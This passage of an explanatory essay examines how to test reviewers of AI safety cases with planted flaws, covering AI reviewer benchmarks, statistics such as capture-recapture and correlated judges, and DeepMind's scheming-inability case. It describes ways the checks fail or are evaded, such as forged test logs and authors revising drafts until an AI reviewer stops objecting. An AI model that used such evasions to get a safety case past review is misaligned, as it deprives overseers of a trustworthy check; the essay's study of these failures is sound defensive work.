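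Three of the other systems were reviewers that anyone can use. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the first 15 pages, found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics, the only field in which the researchers ran it. The other two were small open models trained to review papers or find errors in them. Both found less than 3% of the errors in each field, including machine learning, the field they had been trained on.

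The last system, Skepthical, was the researchers' own. It combines models from three companies, opens cited papers and runs code to check numbers. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. The researchers fixed its design before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they could not have tuned it to those papers. GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt found 68.9% and 76.1%, and neither difference is statistically significant. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, compared with an average of $0.55 and two minutes for a single model with the detailed instructions.

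The next table shows the average detection rates of the stronger reviewers (all but the two small open models) by type of error and how glaring it was.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle, clear, blatant | Machine learning: subtle, clear, blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9%, 13%, 24% | 22%, 31%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 59%, 72% | 57%, 70%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 40%, 59% | 55%, 59%, 64% |
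| General | 54%, 41%, 69% | 71%, 45%, 81% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to find in every row, but the upward trend was statistically significant in both fields only for citations. The "clear" general errors are the most relevant to safety cases. They include methods that don't match the results and references to evidence that isn't in the paper. The reviewers found only 41% to 45% of these errors.

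Errors about cited work were the hardest to find, because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to notice them. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of these errors, and none of the other 11 systems found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical missed citation errors mainly because it had never selected the claims for checking.

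Without opening any sources, the single models given detailed instructions found 47% of the citation errors in machine learning but only 17% in astrophysics. Some of the machine learning errors were easier, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this explains only about a quarter of the gap. They attribute most of it to the models having learned more of the machine learning literature in training. That knowledge won't help with the case for Model M, because the tools an unreleased model had in its tests aren't listed in any published paper. An AI reviewer has to open the tool lists (E4), and the tester should check whether it does.

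False alarms were fairly rare. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's objections to clean copies were clearly false, excluding the two small open models. In machine learning, the figure was 11.5% to 22.7% for the three single models with detailed instructions and below 10% for the other six systems. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

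These figures are shares of objections, not of clean papers that the systems would reject. Skepthical raised about seven objections per clean astrophysics paper, and hardly any were clearly false. An editor who rejected every paper with at least one objection that wasn't clearly false could reject nearly all the clean papers. Zubeldia and colleagues did not measure acceptance, so a low false alarm rate in their benchmark is not evidence about the acceptance difference.

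They also checked whether different systems found the same errors in astrophysics papers. Pairwise correlations among six reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no more overlap than their detection rates would produce by chance. Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions, two of the best systems, had a correlation of only 0.27, and about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers. A second AI reviewer of a different design can therefore catch many errors that the first one missed. The systems agreed more about which papers were hard overall. Within a paper, finding one error did not make a system noticeably more likely to find another, so a reviewer that catches one flaw in a safety case may still have missed others.

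The newest models in this benchmark were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably find more of these errors. It is less clear how much better they would be at judging whether experiments are adequate or whether an important control is missing. Zubeldia and colleagues left out such questions because they lack a clear right answer. A reviewer of Model M's case faces this kind of question when deciding whether 40 failed tasks are enough evidence about a real attack.

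### Why the detection rates differ so much

Teo and colleagues report a rate that seems to differ from most others. Their system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems. Part of the improvement came from using a different model. When the researchers ran one of the older systems on the same Claude model, it caught far more contradictions than before, but still fewer than their own system.

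The scoring rule also raised the detection rate. Teo and colleagues ran their system four times on each paper and counted a contradiction as caught if any of the four reviews identified it. A reviewer with a 27% chance of finding an error in one reading, like ProReviewer, would find it at least once in four independent readings 72% of the time (1 − 0.73^4 ≈ 0.72). Repeat readings aren't fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but reviewers of similar ability could still score as far apart as 27% and 70% under the two scoring rules.

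| Test | Instructions | What counts as a detection | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | List passages likely to contain a major error | One of ten passages contains the error | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | Review the paper | The review mentions the error as a weakness | 27% |
| Teo and colleagues, contradictions of main claims | Review the paper | Any of four reviews identifies the contradiction | More than 70% |
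| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | Check citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues | A panel of AI judges finds the error in the review | 81% |

AI reviewers usually find more errors when asked for errors than when asked for a review. Xi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them but did better when asked for errors. Results on real mistakes show a similar pattern. Teo and colleagues also tested their system on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained the withdrawal. Its reviews identified the stated reason in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar complaint counted. In an earlier study that Dycke and Gurevych cite, the much weaker GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors in withdrawn papers, using a prompt designed to extract errors. The gap between the two results may have causes besides the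 prompt.

The type of error matters because reviewers can find some errors using only background knowledge. Dycke and Gurevych suspect that this explains the 40%, since a model can recognise a wrong version of a standard formula without following the paper's argument. Finding the errors they planted themselves requires comparing one part of a paper with another. Many of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted also require a comparison, but often only between two numbers.

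The gap between planted contradictions and withdrawn papers suggests that detection rates for planted flaws may not carry over to native ones, but it has several possible causes. Authors' explanations for withdrawing a paper are often vague. One author wrote only that there was "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the strict rule gave no credit to a review that had called the proof of that lemma unconvincing. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, while the systems had been designed for machine learning papers.

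Length probably makes detection harder, although none of these tests isolated its effect. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers of at most 20 pages. Teo and colleagues gave their main reviewer only the first ten pages, after noticing that models understood long documents less well. The assurance cases in *LLMs as Judges* had between 24 and 76 parts, but the same paper mentions an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. Finding out how an AI reviewer would handle a case of that size requires testing it on one.

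### Human reviewers with AI help

An AI reviewer will often give its findings to a person who makes the decision. No published trial seems to have compared people's decisions on flawed and clean safety cases with and without an AI critic's notes. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They worry that automation will tempt people to skip the thinking, which is the hard part of the work.

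An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose people working alone find 50% of the flaws in a set of safety cases, and an AI critic's notes correctly describe 60%. With the notes, people confirm 90% of the flaws the critic found, which is 54% of the total. If they search for the flaws the critic missed as hard as they would alone, and find half of them, they reach 74%. But if they mostly trust the notes and find only 10% of the missed flaws, they reach 58%, slightly less than the notes alone.

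A note can also be harder to confirm than it seems. ProReviewer links each point in its review to a log of what it found in the paper, so that people can check its reasoning. In the *ProReviewer* study, two human reviewers checked 120 of these points. The log supported 98% of the points, but only 87% of the log entries were faithful to the paper. Some of the unfaithful entries gave a number from the wrong row or column of a table. Someone who checked the review only against the log would have missed these mistakes, so a safety reviewer should trace each note back to the original evidence.

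Models may help more with some parts of a review than others. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that AI help with steps that need wide knowledge while people check the logic, and they cite an earlier study in which human reviewers benefited from such help. Their advice is based partly on models that could not follow a paper's reasoning, so it may already be out of date. When Teo and colleagues asked authors about reviews of their own papers, the authors found the system useful but disagreed most with the weaknesses it identified. Authors are not neutral judges of their own papers' weaknesses, and their opinions don't show whether the reviews would have improved anyone's decisions.

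A proper trial would randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with an AI critic's notes, or with a checklist of common defeaters. Graydon and Lehman propose the checklist as a cheaper alternative that any AI tool should outperform. Some planted flaws should be ones the critic misses, to test whether reviewers with its notes stop looking for other flaws. The trial also needs clean copies, with no planted flaws. If the critic raises seven objections to a clean case, as Skepthical did on average in astrophysics, reviewers may start rejecting sound cases along with flawed ones.

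For a few dollars, someone writing a safety case can run a public AI reviewer on each draft and revise until it raises no serious objections. The remaining flaws will then mostly be ones it can't detect, so it will add little when the review board runs it again. A tester can measure this effect by having someone revise the flawed copies with the board's own AI reviewer, keeping the planted flaw in place, before the board sees them.

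## Calculating what the results say

Suppose 60 reviewers have read the case for Model M, half of them the clean copy and half a copy with a critical flaw. Of the 30 who read the clean copy, 24 accepted it, compared with 12 of the 30 who read the flawed copy. The acceptance difference is 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. Another 60 reviewers would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the tester should also report a 95% interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 tests:

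difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the acceptance rate and number of reviewers for the clean copy, and p₂ and n₂ are the same for the flawed copy. The square root is √(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.4 × 0.6/30) ≈ 0.115, so the interval is 40 ± 23 percentage points, or roughly 17 to 63. The flaw clearly reduced acceptance, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

The earlier invented results, with 40 reviewers per version and acceptance rates of 75% and 55%, are weaker still. The difference was 20 points, with an interval from about 0 to 40. With acceptance rates of 80% and 40%, the tester would need about 154 reviewers per version to estimate the difference to within ten points either way.

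The formula fails when every reviewer gives the same answer. If none of 20 reviewers accepts the flawed copy, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The tester should instead find the highest true rate that could plausibly produce no acceptances. At a true rate of 14%, all 20 reviewers would reject the copy about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so 14% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For n reviewers, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

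### Spreading reviews over cases and flaws

The interval of 17 to 63 points applies to similar reviewers reading the same two copies, but not to other safety cases or flaws, because all 60 people were reacting to one flaw in one document.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) write in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that psychologists often make the same mistake. A memory researcher who asks people to learn a list of words wants her result to hold for other people and other words. If she averages each person's score over the list and runs the usual test, she has allowed for chance in her choice of people but not in her choice of words. She will then too often report effects that disappear with a new list. Judd and colleagues think this explains many failed replications.

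A rough calculation shows how much it matters for safety cases. Suppose the true acceptance difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. The standard error for cases in general is then

√(v + s²/k)

where v is the squared standard error due to the reviewers, s is the 20 points and k is the number of cases. The table assumes an observed difference of 40 points and equal numbers of clean and flawed readings.

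| Design | 95% interval for cases in general |
|---|---|
| One case, 60 reviews | −5 to 85 points |
| One case, 6,000 reviews | 1 to 79 points |
| Ten cases, six reviews each | 14 to 66 points |
| Thirty cases, two reviews each | 16 to 64 points |

Spreading the original 60 reviews over ten cases helps more than recruiting 100 times as many reviewers for one case. The 20-point figure is an assumption, though, and a tester with only one case cannot check it.

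With several cases, she can estimate the variation from her data. Judd and colleagues recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation among people and among materials at the same time. For accept-or-reject decisions, a suitable model is

log odds of acceptance = b₀ + b₁F + rᵢ + cⱼ + dⱼF

F is 1 for a flawed copy and 0 for a clean one, and b₁ is the average effect of the flaws. The term rᵢ is how lenient reviewer i is, cⱼ is how acceptable case j is without the flaw, and dⱼ is how much more or less the flaw matters in case j than on average. Medical imaging uses a similar method for studies in which several doctors read the same scans. *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), a tutorial from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls it multi-reader, multi-case analysis and notes that its results generalise to both readers and cases.

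The ten-case design needs only 30 people if each reads two cases, one clean and one flawed. Each case gets three clean and three flawed readings, and differences in leniency between reviewers mostly cancel out because everyone reads one of each kind. However, the tester would need to give each person several cases of each kind to distinguish a reviewer who is insensitive to flaws from one who was unlucky.

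She should also plant each type of flaw in several cases, and several types in separate copies of each case. If the altered tool list appears only in Model M's case and reviewers miss it, she can't tell whether the flaw or the case was the reason.

### From acceptance to soundness

Someone relying on an accepted safety case wants to know how likely it is to be unsound. Because soundness comes in degrees, the tester first has to choose a cut-off, such as calling a case unsound if it contains at least one critical flaw. Bayes' rule then gives

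share of accepted cases that are unsound = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

where u is the share of submitted cases that are unsound, a₁ is the acceptance rate for unsound cases and a₀ is the rate for sound ones.

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 cases, 300 of them unsound, and accept 80% of the sound cases and 40% of the unsound ones. They accept 560 sound cases and 120 unsound ones, so about 18% of the accepted cases are unsound (120 of 680). If they accepted only 10% of the unsound cases, the share would be about 5% (30 of 590).

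A planted-flaw test can estimate the two acceptance rates if reviewers treat native flaws like planted ones and the clean copies are sound. It can't estimate the 30%, because the tester chose how many copies would be flawed. The next table shows how the answer changes when the 30% assumption changes, with reviewers accepting 80% of sound cases throughout.

| Share of submitted cases that are unsound | Unsound share of accepted cases, if reviewers accept 40% of unsound ones | The same, if they accept 10% |
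|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 54% | 23% |

The share of accepted cases that are unsound can therefore be the same for a fairly lax board with good authors as for a strict board with poor authors. An organisation could estimate the share of submissions that are unsound, rather than guess it, by having experts each spend several weeks reviewing a random sample of past submissions, although the experts would miss some flaws too.

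The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a case is unsound by a₁/a₀. In the example this is 0.4/0.8 = ½, so the odds fall from 30:70 to 15:70. A board that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance provides no information.

This ratio can differ greatly between boards with the same acceptance difference. One board might accept 90% of clean copies and 50% of flawed ones, while another accepts 45% and 5%, a difference of 40 points for both. But if 30% of submissions are unsound, 19% of the first board's accepted cases are unsound, compared with about 5% of the second's. The second board also rejects more than half of the sound cases. The tester should therefore report both acceptance rates as well as the difference.

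Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 24 of 30 clean copies and 12 of 30 flawed ones accepted, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.80. Even if exactly 30% of submissions are unsound, that range means that between 12% and 26% of accepted cases could be unsound. A board that accepted none of 20 flawed copies might still accept 14% of unsound cases. If it did, 7% of the cases it accepted would be unsound.

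These percentages describe a board's accepted cases as a group. The reviewers' comments and the evidence in a particular case should change the estimate for that case, so it shouldn't simply be labelled "82% likely to be sound". Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an individual argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. Most of the proposals included an illustration but no empirical test. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

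### Estimating unfound flaws from planted ones

Mills's method estimates how many native flaws reviewers have missed. Suppose a tester plants 20 flaws across several safety cases. Reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 native flaws that experts confirm. If they found the same share of native flaws as of planted ones, then

native flaws in total = native flaws found × planted flaws ÷ planted flaws found = 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40

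and ten native flaws remain unfound.

The result depends on Mills's assumption that planted and native flaws are equally easy to detect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an argument by Musa and others that seeded software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewers found 75% of the planted flaws but only half of the native ones, there would be 60 native flaws, with 30 still unfound. If the tester had discarded the planted flaws that seemed too easy, the estimate of native flaws could instead be too high.

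Even if the assumption holds, 20 planted flaws give only a rough estimate. If reviewers detect 15 of the 20, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 53% to 89%, so the estimated total number of native flaws ranges from 34 to 56.

The tester can relax the assumption by making a separate estimate for each type of flaw. Suppose she planted ten contradictions and ten errors of reasoning, and reviewers found all the contradictions but only five of the reasoning errors. If they also found 30 native flaws, of which 10 were contradictions and 20 were reasoning errors, she would estimate that the case originally contained 10 native contradictions and 40 native reasoning errors, leaving 20 flaws unfound. An American report from 1977, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, analyses a version of this method with categories of difficulty. The method still assumes that planted and native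 flaws in the same category are equally easy to find, and as the number of categories grows, each soon contains too few flaws for a stable estimate.

*Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" but still prefers an estimate with known weaknesses to a guess. It recommends making several estimates by different methods.

### Estimating unfound flaws from overlap

Capture–recapture needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. In a review, the first reader's findings are the marked animals and the second reader's are the second catch. If the second reader finds a quarter of the flaws the first one found, she has presumably found about a quarter of all the flaws. This gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

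total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each reader found, and m is the number both found.

The first safety case that Greenwell and colleagues examined, EUROCONTROL's case for flying aircraft closer together, provides real numbers. One reader marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, and 29 of these were distinct, so they shared 15 + 18 − 29 = 4. The estimate is 15 × 18 ÷ 4 ≈ 68 fallacies, of which the readers missed 39. Chapman's version, which is less biased for small numbers and still works when the readers share nothing, gives a lower figure:

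total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 16 × 19 ÷ 5 − 1 ≈ 60

A difference of one shared finding can change the answer a great deal. With three shared fallacies, Lincoln–Petersen would give 90, and with five it would give 54. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore prefer intervals to single figures. For Chapman's estimate, the standard error is

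√((n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))) ≈ 17.7

The 95% interval is then 25 to 94. The readers had already found 29, so the interval puts the number they missed between 0 and 65.

The shared findings make the estimate even less credible. In all four, the evidence did not bear on the claim above it, and all four are instances of the repeated inference that reader A got tired of marking. The overlap therefore depends on when reader A stopped marking it.

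| Fallacies counted | Reader A | Reader B | Shared | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 18 | 4 | 68 | 60 |
| Repeated inference counted once | 12 | 4 | 1 | 48 | 32 |
| Without that type of fallacy | 10 | 3 | 0 | None (division by zero) | 43 |

The figure of 43 in the last row is no more reliable than the others. When two readers find 13 fallacies between them and agree on none, we can infer that there are probably quite a few more, but not how many.

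The overlap was more ordinary in the third safety case, the study of Europe's whole airspace. One reader marked ten fallacies and the other eight. Four of these were the same, and they were of two different types. The readers found 14 distinct fallacies between them, and the estimated total is 20 by the Lincoln–Petersen formula and 19 by Chapman's. Anyone using the method should look at which findings the readers shared before dividing by the number shared.

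### How accurate these estimates are in software inspections

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight NASA professionals had inspected each document separately. The researchers grouped the inspectors into every possible team of a given size, estimated the number of defects from the overlap in what each team's members found, and compared the estimate with the known number.

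The estimates were usually too low. For teams of two, the three steadiest methods fell short by a median of 36%, 45% and 52%, and for teams of three by 28% to 34%. Other methods were closer on average but occasionally far too high, in one case 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues advise against using capture–recapture with fewer than four inspectors, though they mention another study in which some methods worked reasonably well with three.

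With four or more inspectors, methods that let some defects be harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. The researchers recommend one of these, the jackknife. In its simplest form, it adds to the number of distinct flaws found a correction for those that only one reader found:

total = D + f × (k − 1) ÷ k

where D is the number of distinct flaws, f is the number that only one reader found and k is the number of readers. If five reviewers find 30 flaws, 12 of which only one of them noticed, the estimate is 30 + 12 × 4/5 ≈ 40. For Greenwell's first case, it gives 29 + 25 × 1/2 ≈ 42, far below the other two estimates. With two readers, this formula can never give more than one and a half times the number they found, so it is bound to be too low when they have missed most of the flaws.

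Since the estimates are usually too low, an organisation might try to correct them using data from its past inspections. Briand and colleagues found that multiplying by a constant improved the median but made individual estimates more erratic. For pairs using the jackknife, the variance almost quadrupled. Estimates that had been far too low remained too low, while those that had needed little correction became too high.

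Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimation and had more success with a different correction, which separated defects that many inspectors found from those that few did. However, their inspectors were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, which are very different from flaws in a safety argument.

A later review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that practical experience with the method was lacking. Walia and Carver (2008) point out in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that earlier evaluations used documents with a known number of defects, and they argue for testing the method on naturally occurring ones.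 Nobody seems to have tested it on safety cases. A tester could do so easily by applying it to her planted flaws alone, since she knows how many there are.

### Reviewers who share blind spots

Capture–recapture gives low estimates mainly because reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose a set of safety cases contains 40 flaws, 20 of them easy (each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one) and 20 hard (a 10% chance). Two reviewers working separately will each find about 20 flaws, and about 16.4 of these will be found by both. Lincoln–Petersen then estimates the total as 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 24. Together the reviewers have found nearly 24, so they will conclude that almost no flaws are left, although about 16 remain.

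Reviewers with different specialities can cause the opposite error. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* explains that two people who use different techniques share fewer findings than chance would predict, which makes the estimate too high. A real review may have both effects, and the tester won't know which is larger.

Shared blind spots also make extra reviewers less useful. Each reviewer in the example finds half of the flaws on average. Five reviewers together would find nearly all of the easy flaws but only 41% of the hard ones (1 − 0.9^5), or about 70% overall. If their misses were independent, they would find 97% (1 − 0.5^5).

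Statisticians summarise this loss as an effective number of reviewers:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, ten reviewers count as ten, and if r is 1 they count as one. However many reviewers there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

Researchers have measured r for panels of AI judges.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
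|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The first two rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which judges chose the better of two answers. The leading models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate than the small ones, but when one was wrong, the others tended to be wrong too. Using models from different companies did not make their errors noticeably more independent.

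In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges on a task closer to checking a step in an argument. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were correct on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been correct 99.99% of the time. The result has limits, because the right answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people, some items were ambiguous, and the models are no longer new.

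Running one model several times probably helps least. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product data for online shops. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt helped less than changing the family. If 30 runs of one AI reviewer had a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as two independent reviewers (30 ÷ [1 + 29 × 0.5] ≈ 1.9).

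Treating such runs as independent also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues ran significance tests on many samples of 100 pairs of answers, using the votes of their ten-judge panel (five small models with two prompts each). In one category of questions, 79% of the samples gave a significant result when they counted every vote as a separate observation, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once. A tester with 30 runs per copy should likewise average them and count each copy once.

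The effective number describes how precisely a panel's average error rate is known, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a panel of the three leading models in the table was still slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). When the task is finding flaws, one good objection may be enough, so a weaker reviewer with different blind spots could be worth adding if someone has time to check its false alarms.

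Planted flaws are a convenient way to choose a new reviewer. The tester has a list of the flaws, so she can see which ones each candidate misses and pick the candidate that catches the most flaws the current reviewers overlooked.

Correlation between reviewers' errors also affects how likely a case accepted by several reviewers is to be sound. In the earlier example, 30% of submitted cases were unsound, and one acceptance halved the odds that a case was unsound. If five reviewers with those acceptance rates all accepted a case and their errors were independent, the odds would halve five times, and the chance that the case was unsound would fall to about 1.3%. If all five were copies of one model that always gave the same verdict, the chance would be 18%, the same as after one acceptance.

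## What a detection rate does and does not show

Suppose a review board rejects 90% of copies with a planted critical flaw and accepts 80% of the clean ones. If 30% of the cases it receives are unsound, then by Bayes' rule about 5% of the cases it accepts are unsound. That figure holds for real cases only if planted flaws resemble naturally occurring ones, the test resembles a real review, reviewers act on the serious flaws they find, serious flaws are visible in the documents, and authors do not adapt to what reviewers catch. Any of these conditions could be false without the test results showing it.

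### How closely planted flaws resemble native ones

A tester can raise or lower the detection rate a great deal by choosing easier or harder flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. The models had little trouble with his first errors, which were basic, so he wrote harder ones, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The experiment doesn't show which set is closer to the mistakes psychologists really make. Litvak also spread the errors evenly over the categories of a taxonomy, though some kinds of error are probably much more common than others.

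He considers using the detection rate to correct for this. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, there would be ten times as many errors of that type as they report. But this assumes that reviewers catch native errors at the same rate as planted ones, and it gives no estimate for a type that nobody catches.

If the tester reports a separate rate for each type of flaw, native flaws only need to be about as hard to find as planted ones of the same type, and planted software faults have sometimes met that standard. For scientific papers, the evidence is mixed. The system that Teo and colleagues built did much better on planted contradictions than on withdrawn papers. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a single request, found 16 of 29 native errors (55%) in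 proofs and equations that had led to a correction or retraction. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, the same model with detailed instructions found 45% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics papers. The papers, prompts and scoring rules all differed, so planted errors could still be easier or harder to find than native ones.

Better evidence would come from having the same reviewers look for planted and native flaws in the same safety cases. A separate team of experts would first spend months cataloguing the native flaws, and the tester would then compare the two detection rates for each type of flaw. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *To Err Is Human* with a checker built on GPT-5. It found 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had planted in copies of five of their own papers. In 60 other published papers it flagged 316 possible mistakes, of which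 the researchers confirmed 263. But nobody listed the mistakes it missed in those 60 papers, so there is no native detection rate to compare with the 60%.

### How closely the test resembles a real review

Reviewers in a test often know that someone may have planted a flaw, and no product launch depends on their answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that developers under commercial pressure are likely to want a quicker review than the one it describes. A board that finds 90% of planted flaws in a month may find far fewer if it has only a week and the developer has already announced a launch date.

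The detection rate is a useful upper limit on the real rate if test conditions are easier than real ones, as when the test is announced and reviewers have plenty of time. But some test conditions make reviewers do worse. Volunteers may not try very hard when nothing depends on the result. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, add that practising professionals are hard to recruit and that experimenters have to keep their specimens small to save volunteers' time. An engineer who reads a 20-page extract can't use what she would have learned from the other 400 pages.

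The best check is to compare detection rates within one board. If its members have agreed to unannounced tests over the coming year, the tester can plant similar flaws in their ordinary work and in an announced exercise. Similar rates in both would suggest that knowing about the test makes little difference. The tester could also vary the deadline.

### Whether reviewers act on what they find

A reviewer can describe a planted flaw accurately and still approve the safety case, so a detection rate does not show whether finding the flaw affected the decision. Google DeepMind did something similar with its own safety case when it listed several defeaters, called them important, and maintained that the case would hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable.

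Measuring the acceptance difference partly answers this objection, because it covers reviewers' decisions as well as their comments. But rejecting an invented case has no consequences, unlike rejecting a real one. For real cases, an organisation could count from its records how often a finding that reviewers graded critical led to a repair, a delay or a refusal.

Reviewers can also report so many flaws that their findings don't help with the decision. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors. All three answered yes for most of the articles, and one answered yes for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals.

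Reviewers have to judge which flaws matter, and people can disagree about that even when the list of mistakes is reliable. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes in Bianchi and colleagues' study, the checker, the researchers or both called 100 substantive, but they agreed on only 62 of those.

### Flaws that no reader can see

The premise that serious flaws are visible in the documents is probably the weakest of the five. Suppose half of the unsound cases a board receives have flaws that nobody could find by reading the documents, and the board accepts those cases as often as sound ones. Its detection rate for planted flaws would stay the same, but it would accept 45% of unsound cases instead of 10%, and the unsound share of its accepted cases would rise from 5% to 19%.

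Some of these flaws are hazards that nobody has thought of. Litvak's experiment included a mild version of this problem. The systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, he had removed from one paper the details of the authors' pre-registration (a plan they filed in advance) and their statement that they had reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful psychologist would know to ask for them, because such statements are common in the field. But no reviewer would know to look for a passage about a danger that nobody has imagined, and a tester can't include that danger in her answer key.

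A tester can still check whether reviewers look beyond the text. Barrett's team independently worked out how an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm, then compared the results with DeepMind's argument. They noticed that some risks fell between DeepMind's categories, such as a person misusing a model that is itself misaligned. A tester could remove every trace of a known hazard from a safety case and see whether reviewers doing a similar exercise identify it. The result would be some evidence about whether they would find unknown hazards, though a team that rediscovers a known hazard may still miss a new one.

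An author can also correctly cite false evidence. If someone altered the log of Model M's 40 tests before the author saw it, the safety case would still be internally consistent. A tester who plants a false log has to leave reviewers some way to expose it, such as the test server's records, so her result can't show whether reviewers would catch a forgery that also changed those records.

The third kind of invisible flaw is a wrong theory that the author and the reviewer both believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a prominent critic of safety cases, describes an example in *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and vetted a new air traffic control standard, but she found the analysis behind it "dangerously incomplete". The experts all assumed that accidents happen only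 because components fail, and her team easily found important cases that the analysis had missed.

A planted-flaw test could make this worse if the experts who write the answer key also believe that only component failures cause accidents, because they will count a dissenting reviewer's objection as a false alarm. The tester's best protection is to recruit some adjudicators from a rival school of thought and keep a list of the objections on which the schools divide. If reviewers from both schools object to the same steps in a case, they are less likely to have overlooked something because of a shared theory.

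Citing experts doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who already agrees with a claim might see no reason to read its sources. DeepMind, for example, cited two sources for what it described as expert consensus that a misaligned model needs basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues concluded that these sources supported at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

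### Authors who learn what reviewers catch

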